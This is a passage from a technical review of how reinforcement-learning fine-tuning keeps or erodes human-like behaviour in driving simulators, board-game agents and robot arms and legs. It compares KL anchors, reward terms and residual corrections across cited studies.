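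Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the haste to discounting. With their discount factor of 0.99, reaching the destination earns 0.68 points after 38 steps and 0.53 after 64. If the slower drive is perfectly safe, and a collision subtracts a full point and ends the drive, rushing gives a higher expected reward as long as it causes a collision in fewer than about 9% of drives. The unanchored car collided in 2.7% of its drives, regardless of fault, so under these assumptions hurrying increased its expected reward. With a discount factor of 0.999, arriving 26 steps sooner would add only about 0.025 points.

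Both versions used the same discount factor, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from what the car learned about human driving and how much came from slowing down. A developer could perhaps get part of the improvement by discounting future rewards less. Even with the anchor, the car probably still arrives early, because it takes 64 steps on average to reach the place where the human was at the end of a 90-step recording.

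The anchored policy's 2.0% figure for serious collisions represents about one of its 62 at-fault collisions, so another test set could easily double the percentage or bring it to zero. The unanchored policy had 213 at-fault collisions, and dozens of them involved a speed change of more than 15 mph, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially. The difference is therefore real, even if its exact size is uncertain. Most of it again seems to result from speed.

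On its own, the anchor, a clone trained on 30 minutes of data, reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of test drives. The policy that practised with this anchor and the policy that practised without one both succeeded in 97%. The skill therefore came from practice, and the anchor mainly changed the driving style. For robots, this suggests that a demonstration set too small to teach a task reliably may still be enough to preserve some of the human style.

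The anchor needed a minimum amount of human driving data, however. When it was cloned from only 10 minutes of driving, at-fault collisions fell to 1.4%, but collisions of all kinds rose from 2.7% to 3.9% and the share of clean drives fell to 94%. Going beyond 30 minutes made little difference. The realism score stayed at about 0.725 even with 30 hours, and Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the quality of the clone limits it. The anchored policy also still needed varied practice scenes. When it practised on only 10 scenes instead of 50,000, its at-fault collision rate was 14%.

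Both policies became about equally good at reaching their destinations, but the unanchored policy's measured divergence from the anchor kept growing until training ended. A policy's behaviour can therefore keep changing after its success rate levels off.

### What the driving experiment leaves open

The anchored car left the road about twice as often as the unanchored one. Cornelisse and colleagues don't explain this, but a likely cause is that the anchor drives badly by itself. Robot developers can expect a similar problem, because penalizing departures from the cloned policy also makes its mistakes harder to unlearn.

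A more serious limit is that the other road users were recordings. A recorded driver can't brake for a car that cuts in or take advantage of one that waits. The researchers therefore also tested the policies among simple rule-based cars that keep a safe gap to the vehicle ahead. On 200 scenes chosen for their crossing paths, the 30-minute anchor reduced at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6% among recorded road users, but only from 3.8% to 2.8% among the reactive cars. With the 3-hour anchor, the rate among reactive cars was 3.6%, hardly better than the 3.8% without an anchor. Part of the benefit may come from matching the timing of traffic that can't respond. The rule-based cars are also only a substitute for people, since no human took part in the test.

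The policies also learned from scratch, starting with random actions, so they had no human habits to lose. The experiment therefore measures what a human anchor adds to reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning starts from a policy that already drives somewhat like a person. With enough practice, that policy might become as hasty as the unanchored car, or it might stop changing long before then. The driving results don't show which would happen, but they do show that this reward leads to hasty driving without a human anchor.

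### A more realistic driver that crashes more

Cornelisse and colleagues compared their policies with SMART, an imitation model trained on the entire dataset of 52 days of recorded driving, 2,500 times the 30 minutes used for the anchor. SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755, but it caused collisions in 1.6% of drives, more than twice the rate of the anchored policies. When SMART controlled every road user in a scene, 6.1% of its agents collided, compared with 0.2% for self-play with the 30-minute anchor.

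The two results are compatible because realism scores compare overall patterns in speed and position. An imitation model can look normal nearly all the time and still hit someone after drifting slightly from the recorded situations. Self-play gives a policy long practice at recovering from such drift. On the 200 difficult scenes, though, not every anchored policy beat SMART. Their at-fault rates ranged from 2.1% to 2.8%, and SMART's was 2.7%.

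Safety among people doesn't require human-like behaviour either. In another experiment, the researchers trained agents to drive among recorded traffic instead of copies of themselves. These agents had at-fault collisions in 0.2–0.3% of drives among recorded road users, a lower rate than the anchored self-play policies had. Among copies of themselves, the rate rose to 0.8–1.2%. They had apparently learned what the recorded drivers would do and how to keep clear of them. A pedestrian might be safe near such a car but still find its movements hard to predict.

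### Natural driving through reward design

GIGAFLOW, a self-play driving system from 2025, used no human driving data. Its developers tried to specify good driving in the reward. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, this required nine individually tuned reward terms and random variation in the training conditions. For example, some simulated road users were "blind" to others, so a policy could not rely on everyone else to get out of the way. The resulting policies drove naturally and cautiously.

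GIGAFLOW shows that reinforcement learning can produce natural driving without human data to restrain it. Human knowledge still entered the system through the developers, who knew what natural driving looks like and adjusted the reward until they got it. This method's weakness is that someone has to notice each missing convention. For example, a car can earn a reward for reaching its destination safely even if it drives there in reverse, and the developers may not think to rule this out until they see a simulated car do it.

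Writing nine reward terms may be reasonable for driving, because traffic has written rules and many engineers study it. A household robot would need terms for how to pass a knife, how close to stand to someone who is cooking, and when to wait. Half an hour of demonstrations covers some of this without anyone listing it. But a reward term can enforce a rule that demonstrators often break, such as a speed limit, whereas a human anchor would preserve the violation. The comparison by Cornelisse and colleagues doesn't include GIGAFLOW, so it can't show which approach produces the more human-like driver.

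### Starting from human play is not enough

Researchers had already used the board game Diplomacy to study whether a human starting point protects a policy without any penalty. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and reveal their orders simultaneously. A unit can support another player's move, so players usually need help from their rivals even though only one can win. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to show their intentions through their moves.

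In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared three ways of training by self-play. DORA started from random play. DNVI used nearly the same method but started from a policy cloned from human games. Their own agent, Diplodocus, had a KL penalty that kept its play close to a human clone's throughout training. At intervals, they checked how often each policy's most probable order matched the human player's order in about 630 games kept out of the training data.

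DNVI and DORA both diverged from human play as training went on, while Diplodocus continued to predict human orders well as its results improved. DNVI also did far worse than Diplodocus against six human-like agents. This is close to a direct test of reinforcement fine-tuning without an anchor, and it shows that a policy that starts out human-like does not necessarily stay that way.

Other researchers had seen the same problem earlier. Jacob and colleagues cite work from 2019 in which cooperation between players broke down after reinforcement learning that started from an imitation policy. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, the fine-tuned agent in that work became stronger in games with other self-play agents but weaker in games with agents that imitated people. Testing the new agent only with copies of itself would have shown only the improvement.

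DNVI scored higher when training left part of it unchanged. In this variant, the policy that generated the practice games stayed fixed, and training updated only the estimate of how good each position was. In seven-player games against a mixed group of agents, where an even share of the points is about 14%, the variant averaged 20%, compared with 15% for ordinary DNVI and 13% for DORA. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28% and 29%.

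Bakhtin and colleagues then tested some of the agents in games with people, which the driving study did not do. In 200 anonymous games, each with one agent and six humans, the two Diplodocus agents averaged 27% and 26%, and DORA averaged 13%. The errors were around 4 percentage points, too large to prove that Diplodocus was better than the best human players but small enough to distinguish it from DORA. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three chose a Diplodocus agent as their preferred ally. DNVI did not play in the tournament, so it is unknown how people would have reacted to a fine-tuned agent that had lost its human habits.

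The kind of game partly explains the drift. In a two-player zero-sum game, self-play can find a strategy that does not lose on average to any opponent, including humans. DORA reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy. But when players need each other, many sets of habits can work equally well among those who share them. Copies of one policy change together during self-play, so they can settle on habits that no human shares without this showing in the reward.

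This also limits how far the Diplomacy result applies to robots. A robot that folds shirts alone has no partners whose behaviour could drift along with its own. Its reward might still favour odd motions or strategies, but it would have to do so directly. The result applies best to tasks such as driving or handing someone a cup, and to training in which the simulated partner is another copy of the robot's policy.

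BRBot, another agent in the tournament, complicates the case for the KL penalty. It trained with no penalty on its own moves, but against opponents that played like the human clone. It averaged 23%, statistically indistinguishable from Diplodocus. Practice with human-like partners may therefore account for much of the benefit usually credited to the anchor. Diplodocus itself played under a very weak penalty after the first turn, but it planned as if the other players would stay closer to human habits, to varying degrees. For a robot that works with people, realistic simulated partners might matter as much as a restriction on the robot's own actions.

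### When a little optimisation makes play more human

Jacob and colleagues had earlier varied how strongly agents were kept close to human play, without any reinforcement fine-tuning. They first trained a policy to clone human players. At each turn, the agents then searched for moves with better expected results, subject to a KL penalty for departing from the cloned policy. Because that policy never changed, differences in play came from the search and the strength of the penalty.

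In chess, a clone of online players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted 53.2% of such players' moves. Adding search with a moderately strong pull towards the clone raised accuracy to 54.3%, but with a weak pull it fell to 52.4%. In Go, the clone predicted 57.8% of moves in professional games, compared with 58.5% for search with a moderately strong pull and 57.1% with a weak one. These differences are small, but the standard errors were about 0.1 percentage points. At the settings that predicted people best, the agents with search also beat the plain clones in more than 85% of games.

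Imitation alone was therefore not the most human-like option in these games, probably because strong players think ahead and a clone that responds immediately can't fully reproduce the results of that planning. Some search for better outcomes restores the missing planning, but too much leads to moves that people would not find. The gain was larger for higher-rated players, which supports this explanation. Reinforcement could have a similar effect on a robot trained on demonstrations with clumsy grasps that the operator would have corrected with more practice. Early improvements might bring the robot closer to skilled human behaviour, and later ones might take it further away.

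A penalty can matter a lot when players communicate through conventions, as they do in Hanabi. In this cooperative card game, players can see their partners' cards but not their own, and they give each other a limited number of hints. A hint often conveys more than its literal meaning, so partners need a shared understanding of it. Jacob and colleagues' clone, trained on about 236,000 online games, predicted 63.6% of human moves. Search predicted only 25.3% without a penalty, but 62.4% with a suitable one.

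The penalty did not reduce team performance in that case. When both players used the penalised search, they scored 21.6 out of 25 on average, compared with 20.2 without the penalty and 8.8 for two clones. The clone's mistakes were often catastrophic, and the search avoided those while keeping the human signals. But the scores come from pairs of identical agents, so they do not measure the more interesting result in Hanabi, which is how well a person would have done with any of these agents.

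Both Diplomacy agents and these search agents used reverse KL, while the driving study used forward KL. Jacob and colleagues' search algorithm for chess and Go is closer to forward KL. They found that the exact form of the penalty mattered less than having a reasonable one, though the direction may matter more for a robot.

### Rewarding human-likeness itself

Reinforcement can also be used to increase realism. Developers of self-driving cars need simulated traffic that behaves like real traffic, so their goal is human-likeness. If fine-tuning makes simulated drivers more human-like, then the drift away from human behavior in other experiments comes from what their rewards left out rather than from reinforcement itself.

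*Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a Waymo paper, fine-tuned an imitation model of traffic. The reward penalized each simulated road user in proportion to its distance from the path its real counterpart took, and added a penalty for collisions. The objective had no KL penalty, and the human data influenced training through the reward instead. For the larger of the two models, the overall realism score rose from 0.549 to 0.608, and the average distance from the recorded path fell from 4.5 m to 2.4 m.

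Most of the gain came from fewer collisions and fewer departures from the road, two errors that had accumulated when the clone had to act on its own predictions. On other measures the same model became less human-like:

| Part of the realism score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0.673 | 0.877 |
| Leaving the road | 0.655 | 0.825 |
| Speed | 0.439 | 0.433 |
| Acceleration | 0.241 | 0.220 |
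| Turning speed | 0.502 | 0.455 |
| Turning acceleration | 0.454 | 0.423 |

The simulated cars' positions became more human-like, but their movement became slightly less so. The reward measured only position and collisions, so it didn't directly encourage the cars to accelerate or turn like a person would. Staying close to a recorded path may also require many small corrections that a human driver wouldn't make. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their simple model of vehicle movement can produce physically unrealistic motion, which may have made the problem worse. A robot arm with the same problem would put a cup exactly where a person would, but jerk with each adjustment.

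They also varied the weight of the collision penalty, using their smaller model. Raising it from 0 to 2 improved the collision score from 0.834 to 0.863 and barely changed the distance from human paths. At a weight of 10, the average distance had grown from 2.4 m to 3.1 m and the collision score was back to 0.831, so the heavier penalty made the traffic less human-like without making it safer. They suggest that a policy learns less easily from collisions, which are a sparse and noisy signal, than from a distance it can reduce at every step.

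In *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Pei, Shi and Shen (2025) then rewarded the realism score itself, starting from a version of SMART that had already received further supervised training. Their method, SMART-R1, rewarded simulations that scored above 0.77 and penalised those below it, with a KL penalty to limit how far the model changed. It then returned to supervised training to restore anything that reinforcement had damaged. On the public benchmark, SMART-R1 scored 0.7858, compared with 0.7846 for the model without reinforcement. The speed and acceleration scores stayed the same or rose slightly, unlike in Peng and colleagues' experiment.

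The individual stages are harder to judge. On a sample of 2% of the validation scenes, the score rose from 0.7725 for the original clone to 0.7734 after supervised training, 0.7740 after reinforcement and 0.7746 after the final supervised stage. Reinforcement gave 0.7732 with a KL penalty a tenth as strong and 0.7724 with one ten times stronger. The order is consistent with a moderate penalty working best, but the gaps are tiny. On the full set of about 44,000 scenes, a similar model's score has a standard error of about 0.0003, so the error on a 2% sample would be about seven times larger, or 0.002. Comparing models on the same scenes reduces this uncertainty, but probably not enough to put much trust in differences of 0.0006.

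Pei and colleagues' experiments produced larger losses in realism than gains. All three standard reinforcement algorithms they tried in place of their own made the model less realistic. PPO did the most damage, reducing the score from 0.7734 to 0.7611. They blame unstable training in PPO and misleading comparisons between sampled simulations in the other two. Human-likeness can therefore decline even when the reward encourages it, because the algorithm optimizes the reward poorly, so a fine-tuned robot that becomes less human-like has not necessarily found a shortcut to the reward.

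The cleanest comparison of rewards comes from Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*. They fine-tuned one imitation model several times, each time with a different reward, and tested every version on the full validation set. The realism score rates a group of simulations as a whole, so to reward each simulation individually, they left it out and measured how much the score of the rest changed. A simulation got a higher reward if leaving it out lowered the score, because this meant it had made the group more realistic.

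| Reward in fine-tuning | Realism score |
|---|---|
| None (imitation model) | 0.7804 |
| Realism score | 0.7830 |
| Closeness to the recorded path | 0.7801 |
| No collisions, staying on the road | 0.7786 |
| Both of the last two combined | 0.7803 |

The standard errors are about 0.0003. Realism rose when the reward measured it and fell when the reward covered only safety. Rewarding closeness to the human path as well as safety cancelled the drop. All the runs started from the same model, so this is good evidence that the reward determines whether realism rises or falls.

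The safety reward lowered the score mostly through the part that measures positions relative to the road, which fell from 0.9167 to 0.9117. This was unexpected, because a reward for staying on the road should have raised that part. One possible explanation is that real road users sometimes leave the mapped driving area, for instance to park, and the fine-tuned agents stopped doing so. If so, the agents became less human-like by staying on the road more consistently than people do.

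The gain from the realism reward should be treated with caution, because the same score served as both the reward and the test. Ahmadi and colleagues note that the score is only a proxy for realism. Fine-tuning on realism slightly worsened another measure, the distance between the recorded path and the closest simulated path, which rose from 1.302 m to 1.315 m. That measure is also imperfect, since a realistic driver need not do what one particular person did. Human judges who had not seen the score would be a more convincing test than the score.

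All of these changes are much smaller than the difference between 0.680 and 0.725 in the self-play experiment. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different test procedures. Ahmadi and colleagues also started from a good clone, used a small learning rate, and applied a KL penalty with a target of only 0.01 nats. Under those conditions, a reward with no human term could change the agents' driving only slightly.

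## Robot movement measured before and after fine-tuning

Driving researchers can compare a policy with recordings of real traffic, but robotics researchers rarely have recordings of people doing the robot's task with their own bodies. They usually compare a fine-tuned policy with the imitation-trained policy it started from. This measures drift from the starting policy, which is evidence about human-likeness only if that policy learned from people. Several robot studies started from a script, a control formula or another robot policy instead.

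### Rougher movement in a simulated arm

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark of tabletop and household tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task that people recorded by teleoperation. *SmoothVLA* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare two versions of OpenVLA. One had only supervised training on demonstrations, and the other had the same training followed by reinforcement fine-tuning with a reward for success alone. The table gives the average jerk of the gripper's path, in m/s³, for four groups of ten tasks.

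| Task group | Supervised | After reinforcement | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (layouts vary) | 0.337 | 0.360 | 6.8% |
| Object (objects vary) | 0.374 | 0.390 | 4.3% |
| Goal (goals vary) | 0.383 | 0.407 | 6.3% |
| Long (several steps in a row) | 0.402 | 0.448 | 11.4% |
| Average | 0.374 | 0.402 | 7.5% |

Li and colleagues call the increase in jerk significant but report no error bars or statistical test. Jerk rose in all four groups, but if reinforcement had no effect, all four would still change in the same direction one time in eight, so the pattern is suggestive at best. The increase is also small compared with the distortion already in teleoperated data. In Praveena and colleagues' stacking tasks, jerk was about seven times higher with teleoperation than with bare hands.

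Higher speed may explain part of the increase. Jerk grows with the cube of speed, so a robot that follows the same path in half the time has eight times the jerk. Moving 2.4% faster is enough to raise it by 7.5%. Li and colleagues don't report how long the attempts took. They do show one pair of paths where the difference looks like real roughness. On its way to pick up a can of soup, the fine-tuned arm made detours, doubled back and trembled near the can, while the supervised arm followed a smooth curve. One pair isn't enough to tell how common this was.

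Their remedy is to reward a rough success less than a smooth one:

R = S × (1 − 0.2 × average jerk)

S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a smooth failure receives no reward. If jerk in the reward is on the same scale as in the table, a typical success receives about 0.92 instead of 1. This small reduction can still matter because the training algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with others at the same instruction. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the spread. When every attempt in a group succeeds, a reward for success alone gives the policy nothing to learn from. With jerk included, even a tiny difference in jerk determines which attempts the policy learns to repeat. When some attempts fail, the difference between success and failure outweighs differences in jerk.

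Li and colleagues report that the resulting policy was 13.8% smoother than the one trained with plain reinforcement and 4.5% smoother than the supervised one. These percentages don't quite match the averages they report, because the first implies a jerk of about 0.347 and the second about 0.357. Both values are below the supervised policy's 0.374, so the new reward more than recovered the lost smoothness.

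The new term did not visibly reduce success. On the Spatial tasks, the policy succeeded in 85.6% of attempts, compared with 84.5% for plain reinforcement. With the objects rearranged, the figures were 64.4% and 55.7%. The arm may have moved more slowly, however. Following the same path 5% more slowly would reduce jerk by about 14%, so without durations it's unclear whether the arm became steadier or just slower. The new term also doesn't refer to human behavior, so a strategy that no person would use can earn the full reward if the arm carries it out smoothly.

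### Smoother than the demonstrations

On the same benchmark, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Human Demonstrations*, got the opposite result. For each task, they cloned a small diffusion policy from a few human demonstrations, then trained it further by trial and error, with a reward for completing the task. The resulting policy had lower jerk than the human demonstrations and finished sooner. A second policy, which drew its actions from a bell curve, had higher jerk than both the diffusion policy and the demonstrations, and visibly jittered towards the end of the task.

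Neither policy had a reward for smoothness, so the way a policy generates its actions seems to matter a lot. Yang and colleagues' diffusion policy refines a whole sequence of actions together, which they say makes a single sudden movement harder to learn than a smooth one. If they are right, the extra jerk in Li and colleagues' experiment may come from how OpenVLA chooses its movements rather than from reinforcement itself.

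The diffusion policy lost variety, however. Yang and colleagues compared 50 successful attempts at putting a bowl on a cabinet. The human demonstrations varied widely because different operators did the task in different ways, whereas the policy did nearly the same thing every time. The theory predicts this kind of concentration on one strategy. Most of the ways people did the task disappeared, but the robot could still resemble one practised person, who may also repeat the same movement. The repetition could even make the robot easier to predict for someone who works beside it every day.

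The experiment also aimed to replace human demonstrations. Yang and colleagues trained a larger VLA on the diffusion policies' attempts, and it succeeded in 81.9% of tests, compared with 76.6% for the same model trained on human data. Human data still helped on unfamiliar tasks, where a mixture of both sources reached 5.2% and neither source alone exceeded 2.1%. Even so, the results give developers a reason to clone from machine-made demonstrations. An anchor policy trained on them would hold later training close to an earlier robot's style, and only indirectly to people's.

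### Shorter routes from a scripted start

In *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Octo, a small VLA, on ten simulated tasks such as opening a window and closing a drawer. The demonstrations came from a rule-based program that ships with the simulator, so the starting behaviour wasn't human.

After reinforcement, which started from 10 demonstrations per task, the robot needed an average of 42.17 steps. With supervised training only, it needed 66.62 steps with 10 demonstrations per task and 65.65 with 100, so the number of demonstrations hardly affected speed. The success rate of supervised training rose from 70% with 10 demonstrations to 89% with 100, compared with 93% after reinforcement. The step counts average only the shortest tenth of each policy's episodes, so they describe the robot's fastest attempts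 rather than typical ones.

The robot saved steps partly by changing its strategy. To open the window, the supervised policy raised the arm, lowered it again and then pushed, whereas the reinforced policy went straight to the handle. To close the drawer, the supervised policy located the handle first and took 78 steps in all. The reinforced policy pushed the drawer shut in 18. The new strategy clearly departs from the demonstrations, but it may be closer to what people do, since few people feel for the handle before pushing a drawer shut.

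The training method included an imitation term throughout, at first using only scripted demonstrations. It then added the robot's own successes, provided they were no longer than the longest scripted demonstration, so the policy increasingly copied itself. When Wang and colleagues kept the original demonstrations fixed on a pushing task, further training brought only marginal improvement. An imitation term therefore preserves a human style only while the behavior it imitates comes from people.

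Reinforcement learning without demonstrations never succeeded on five of the ten tasks. But on four of the other five, it also took fewer steps than supervised training with 10 demonstrations, so the shorter routes do not depend on this particular method.

### A walking robot that narrowed its steps

Two research groups have fine-tuned the walk of Digit, a two-legged robot about 1.6 m tall, with opposite results. In *PreCi*, Jung, Gu and colleagues (2025) began with a model-based controller, which calculates each step from a simplified physical model of the robot as a single mass at constant height on weightless legs. A neural network first learned to imitate this controller, then practised in simulation with a reward. The reward had four terms, none of which described the gait. Two rewarded following the commanded speed and turning rate, and two penalised motor torque and torso tilt.

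With plain fine-tuning, Digit began to swing its moving foot inward and take narrower steps. This reduced sideways momentum and steadied the torso, which raised the reward, but it also brought the feet close together. In tests outside the training conditions, the robot often tripped over its own foot. The tripping occurred both in simulation and on the real robot, where the researchers stopped the speed test at 1.0 m/s for safety. They show the narrower steps in images but do not report their width.

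Their remedy adds a penalty for differing from the controller, with a weight that depends on whether the controller's model currently holds. Gu (2026), in *Toward Robust, Contact-Aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-Manipulation*, where the method is renamed PPF, gives the exact form:

penalty = w × (controller's action − policy's action)²

w = 5 × exp(−v²/0.0159)

Here v is the vertical speed of the robot's centre of mass in m/s. On flat ground, v is close to zero and the constant-height assumption holds, so the weight is close to 5. The weight falls to about 2.7 at 0.1 m/s and 0.02 at 0.3 m/s, where the policy is almost free to follow the reward. For a policy that adds random variation of a fixed size to its actions, the squared difference is proportional to a KL divergence, so the method works much like a KL penalty whose strength changes from moment to moment.

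The table shows Gu's results. The slope tests ran in a second simulator that none of the policies had trained in. The error is the deviation from the commanded speed. The slippery board was a whiteboard covered with poppy seeds or olive oil.

| Controller | Error on a 14° slope | Top speed of the real robot | Success on slippery board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based controller | 34.4%, never reached the top | 0.5 m/s | 0% |
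| Plain fine-tuning | 30.7% | Stopped at 1.0 m/s | 40% |
| Constant penalty | 28.7% | 1.1 m/s | 0% |
| Weighted penalty | 18.9% | 1.5 m/s | 100% |

With the constant penalty, the robot stopped tripping but kept the controller's weaknesses, sliding and falling on the slippery board much as the controller did. Varying the penalty's weight let the policy keep the controller's stable walk where it worked and depart from it elsewhere. The board results for the weighted penalty come from five attempts. Plain fine-tuning succeeded in two of three attempts in Jung and colleagues' earlier set, so its true success rate is uncertain. Gu also notes that measuring vertical speed can't detect every failure of the model. A foot can slip sideways while the body stays at the same height, and the penalty then keeps pulling the policy towards poor actions.

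Doing the same with a human teacher would be difficult. Fine-tuning took roughly 400 million simulated steps, and the controller could supply its preferred action at each one. No person can demonstrate that often, and there is no equation for when a person's advice stops applying. The nearest equivalent is probably an anchor that becomes less certain in unfamiliar situations, like the one Rudner and colleagues built.

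The gait was also not especially human. People's hips rise and fall as they walk, while the controller is designed to keep the robot's mass at a constant height. A penalty that preserves the controller's gait also preserves this difference. The experiment is still good evidence that a few plausible reward terms can move a robot away from an imitated way of moving, even when the new way is worse outside the training conditions.

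### The same robot with a gait that survived

Radosavovic, Kamat and colleagues (2024) also fine-tuned a walking policy for Digit in *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*. They first trained a network to predict recorded walking on flat ground, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to handle slopes, obstacles and rough surfaces. The real robot then completed more than four miles of hiking trails. The gaits they plotted before and after fine-tuning were both good and fairly similar. A policy trained from scratch on the same terrain with the same reward walked asymmetrically and dragged its left leg.

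| | Plain fine-tuning by Jung and colleagues | Radosavovic and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the starting gait | Model-based controller | Mostly an earlier robot policy, plus a controller and human motion |
| Reward terms for gait | None | Time each foot spends in the air, symmetry, path of the swinging foot |
| Penalty for leaving the starting policy | None | None described |
| Amount of practice | About 400 million steps | About 100 million steps |
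| Gait afterwards | Narrower, with tripping | Similar to before |

The reward is a more likely explanation for the difference than a penalty, since neither group seems to have used a penalty in training. Radosavovic and colleagues rewarded Digit for lifting its feet, using both legs evenly and swinging each foot along a preset path. If Digit had swung a foot inward, it would have left that path and lost reward. Jung and colleagues' reward had no such term, and the narrow step earned more reward.

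But the reward can't be the whole explanation, because the policy trained from scratch had the same gait terms and still dragged a leg. Gait terms seem to be better at preserving a good walk than at creating one. Jung and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a policy from scratch with about 15 reward terms, including foot air time and a preset swing path. It did well in the training simulator, but it never reached the top of the 14° slope in the second simulator, and on the real robot its foot stuck to the slippery board.

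The data probably helped as well. The main source of Radosavovic and colleagues' recordings was a policy that had learned to walk by reinforcement, probably with a similar reward. Its gait already scored well, so changing it could add little reward. In the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, behaviours with equal rewards keep their original proportions, and the same logic suggests little drift here. The model-based controller's gait had not come from maximising a reward, so changing it could raise the reward more.

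Radosavovic and colleagues also took care to protect the starting policy. They used a small learning rate and less random variation than is usual when training from scratch, so that early exploration would not undo what the network had learned. They made an eighth of the practice terrain flat to preserve the walk on level ground. Neither group varied one of these factors while holding the rest constant, so their relative importance is unknown. A useful test would be to repeat Jung and colleagues' plain fine-tuning with the gait terms added.

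It is also unclear how much human movement there was to preserve. Some recordings came from motion capture and videos of people walking, converted to fit Digit's joints, but the researchers don't report what proportion. These recordings contained body positions but no motor commands. The preserved gait is thus a blend to which a robot policy contributed the most.

A change in gait after fine-tuning is not necessarily a loss of human-likeness. The fine-tuned policy used different hip and knee angles uphill, downhill and on flat ground without being programmed to, and people also adjust their gait to slopes. A fair comparison has to use the same terrain before and after fine-tuning, or it will count sensible adaptation as lost human-likeness.

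### Keeping a skill without keeping the style

In the second simulator, Jung and colleagues' narrow-stepping robot climbed slopes of 10°, 12° and 14° in every trial, while the original controller never reached the top of any. Fine-tuning had also changed the robot's walk enough to make it trip elsewhere, a loss that the success rates on these slopes don't show.

When Hu and colleagues trained VLAs on a series of tasks by reinforcement, success on the earlier tasks fell by less than 2 percentage points on average, and sometimes it rose. With supervised training, it fell by about 79 points. The result held with different camera positions, lighting and task orders, so it is strong evidence that reinforcement can leave skills intact.

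But all their measures count completed tasks. Suppose a robot learns to set a bowl down gently, but after learning four more tasks it drops the bowl from a few centimetres up. If the bowl still lands in the right place, the measured forgetting is zero. The measure also compares later success with success at the end of training on each task, so even if it covered style, it would miss any change in style that reinforcement caused during that training.

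One calculation by Hu and colleagues bears indirectly on style. They estimated how strongly learning a new task would disturb what a network had learned in pretraining, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.02 for a large VLA and 0.16 for a small network. Pretraining teaches a VLA to reproduce demonstrated actions, so a low value suggests that its actions in the demonstrated situations stay much the same. But the estimate is valid only for small changes to the network, and it doesn't describe how the robot performs the new task, where the reward acts and a change of style seems most likely.

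### Is a faster robot less human?

In the driving experiments, speeding up made the cars less human-like, because the recordings showed people driving at their own pace. Arms trained on teleoperated demonstrations, however, can start out slower than people. In the eye-surgery comparison, the median time was three times as long by teleoperation as by hand. A robot that learned from recordings like those could double its speed and still be slower than a person. The 1.8-fold gain in throughput that Nam and colleagues achieved on a real robot is smaller than that threefold difference.

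Many of the seconds that fine-tuning removed also had little to do with how people behave. In 4,500 human demonstrations, Yang and colleagues counted 3,007 moments when the arm was nearly still and the gripper did nothing. They attribute these pauses to hesitation by the operator, and their reinforced policies had none. The simulated scenes contained no other people, so the operators can't have been pausing out of courtesy. Removing the pauses probably brought the movement closer to that of a person using their own hands. In recordings of handovers, the same count would include moments when the operator was waiting for someone to take a cup, and removing those would make the robot less human-like in the conventions it follows.

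Walking gives a clearer picture because typical human speed is well known, at about 1.3 to 1.4 m/s for adults. Digit's model-based controller reached 0.5 m/s, and fine-tuning with the weighted penalty raised that to 1.5 m/s, slightly above human pace. Plain fine-tuning also brought the speed closer to a person's but pulled the feet too close together, so one aspect of motion can become more human while another becomes less so.

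How the robot saves time also matters. A person reaching for a cup slows down before touching it. A robot could shorten the same reach by moving faster throughout, or by skipping the slowdown and arriving at full speed. Both might take the same time, but the second would startle someone holding the cup. Step counts, like those in Wang and colleagues' study, do not distinguish between the two.

For teleoperated tasks, fine-tuning probably makes a robot's pace more human at first, and less human once the robot works faster than a person would by hand. None of these arm studies recorded people doing the tasks by hand, so how close their robots came to that speed is unknown.

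## Methods that limit what reinforcement can change

A KL penalty discourages drift, but a large enough reward can still outweigh it. Some developers instead restrict which parts of the robot's behaviour reinforcement can change. In most of these designs, the cloned policy stays frozen and a much smaller network learns to adjust one thing, such as the policy's movement commands, random input or speed. The choice of what to adjust strongly affects which kind of human-likeness survives.

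### Adding a correction to each action

In residual reinforcement learning, the robot executes the frozen policy's action plus a learned correction:

action = base action + s × correction

Many versions keep each number in the correction between −1 and 1, so the scale s limits how far any single action can move from the clone's. Johannink et al. and Silver et al. separately introduced the method around 2019, mainly to improve conventional hand-designed controllers. Ankile et al. later applied it to cloned policies for precise assembly. Their frozen diffusion policy brings the parts together roughly as the demonstrator did, and a small network adjusts each action so that the parts fit.

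Even when each correction is limited, corrections can add up to a large change in the whole movement. Suppose each action moves the hand a small distance from its current position, and the correction can add at most 1 mm. If it always adds 1 mm to the left and the base policy doesn't react, the hand is 10 cm off after 100 steps, enough to miss a cup or bump into someone nearby. If the base policy instead undoes a tenth of the displacement at every step, the hand settles 10 mm off, because there the base policy removes 1 mm per step, as much as the correction adds. But cloned policies often react badly to positions that their demonstrations don't cover, so the base policy may not pull the hand back at all.

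A correction can also leave the path almost unchanged and still make the movement rough. Yu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Residuals*, estimate jerk from four successive positions of the robot's hand:

jerk = (p₃ − 3p₂ + 3p₁ − p₀) / Δt³

In the main simulated test of smoothness, the positions are 0.05 s apart. If a hand that should be still alternates between 1 mm left and 1 mm right of where it should be, the numerator in the jerk calculation is 8 mm, and the jerk is 0.008/0.05³ = 64 m/s³. The cloned policy in that test averaged 10 m/s³ while doing its task.

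Limiting what reinforcement can change has varying effects on success. In *DIA*, Sohal, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Ankile and colleagues' residual method on a simulated two-arm transport task. It succeeded in 50% of attempts, compared with 90% for a method that could change the diffusion policy itself. Policy Decorator, another residual method, reached 96% on the same task in Yu and colleagues' experiments, so the 50% result probably reflects the particular method or its settings.

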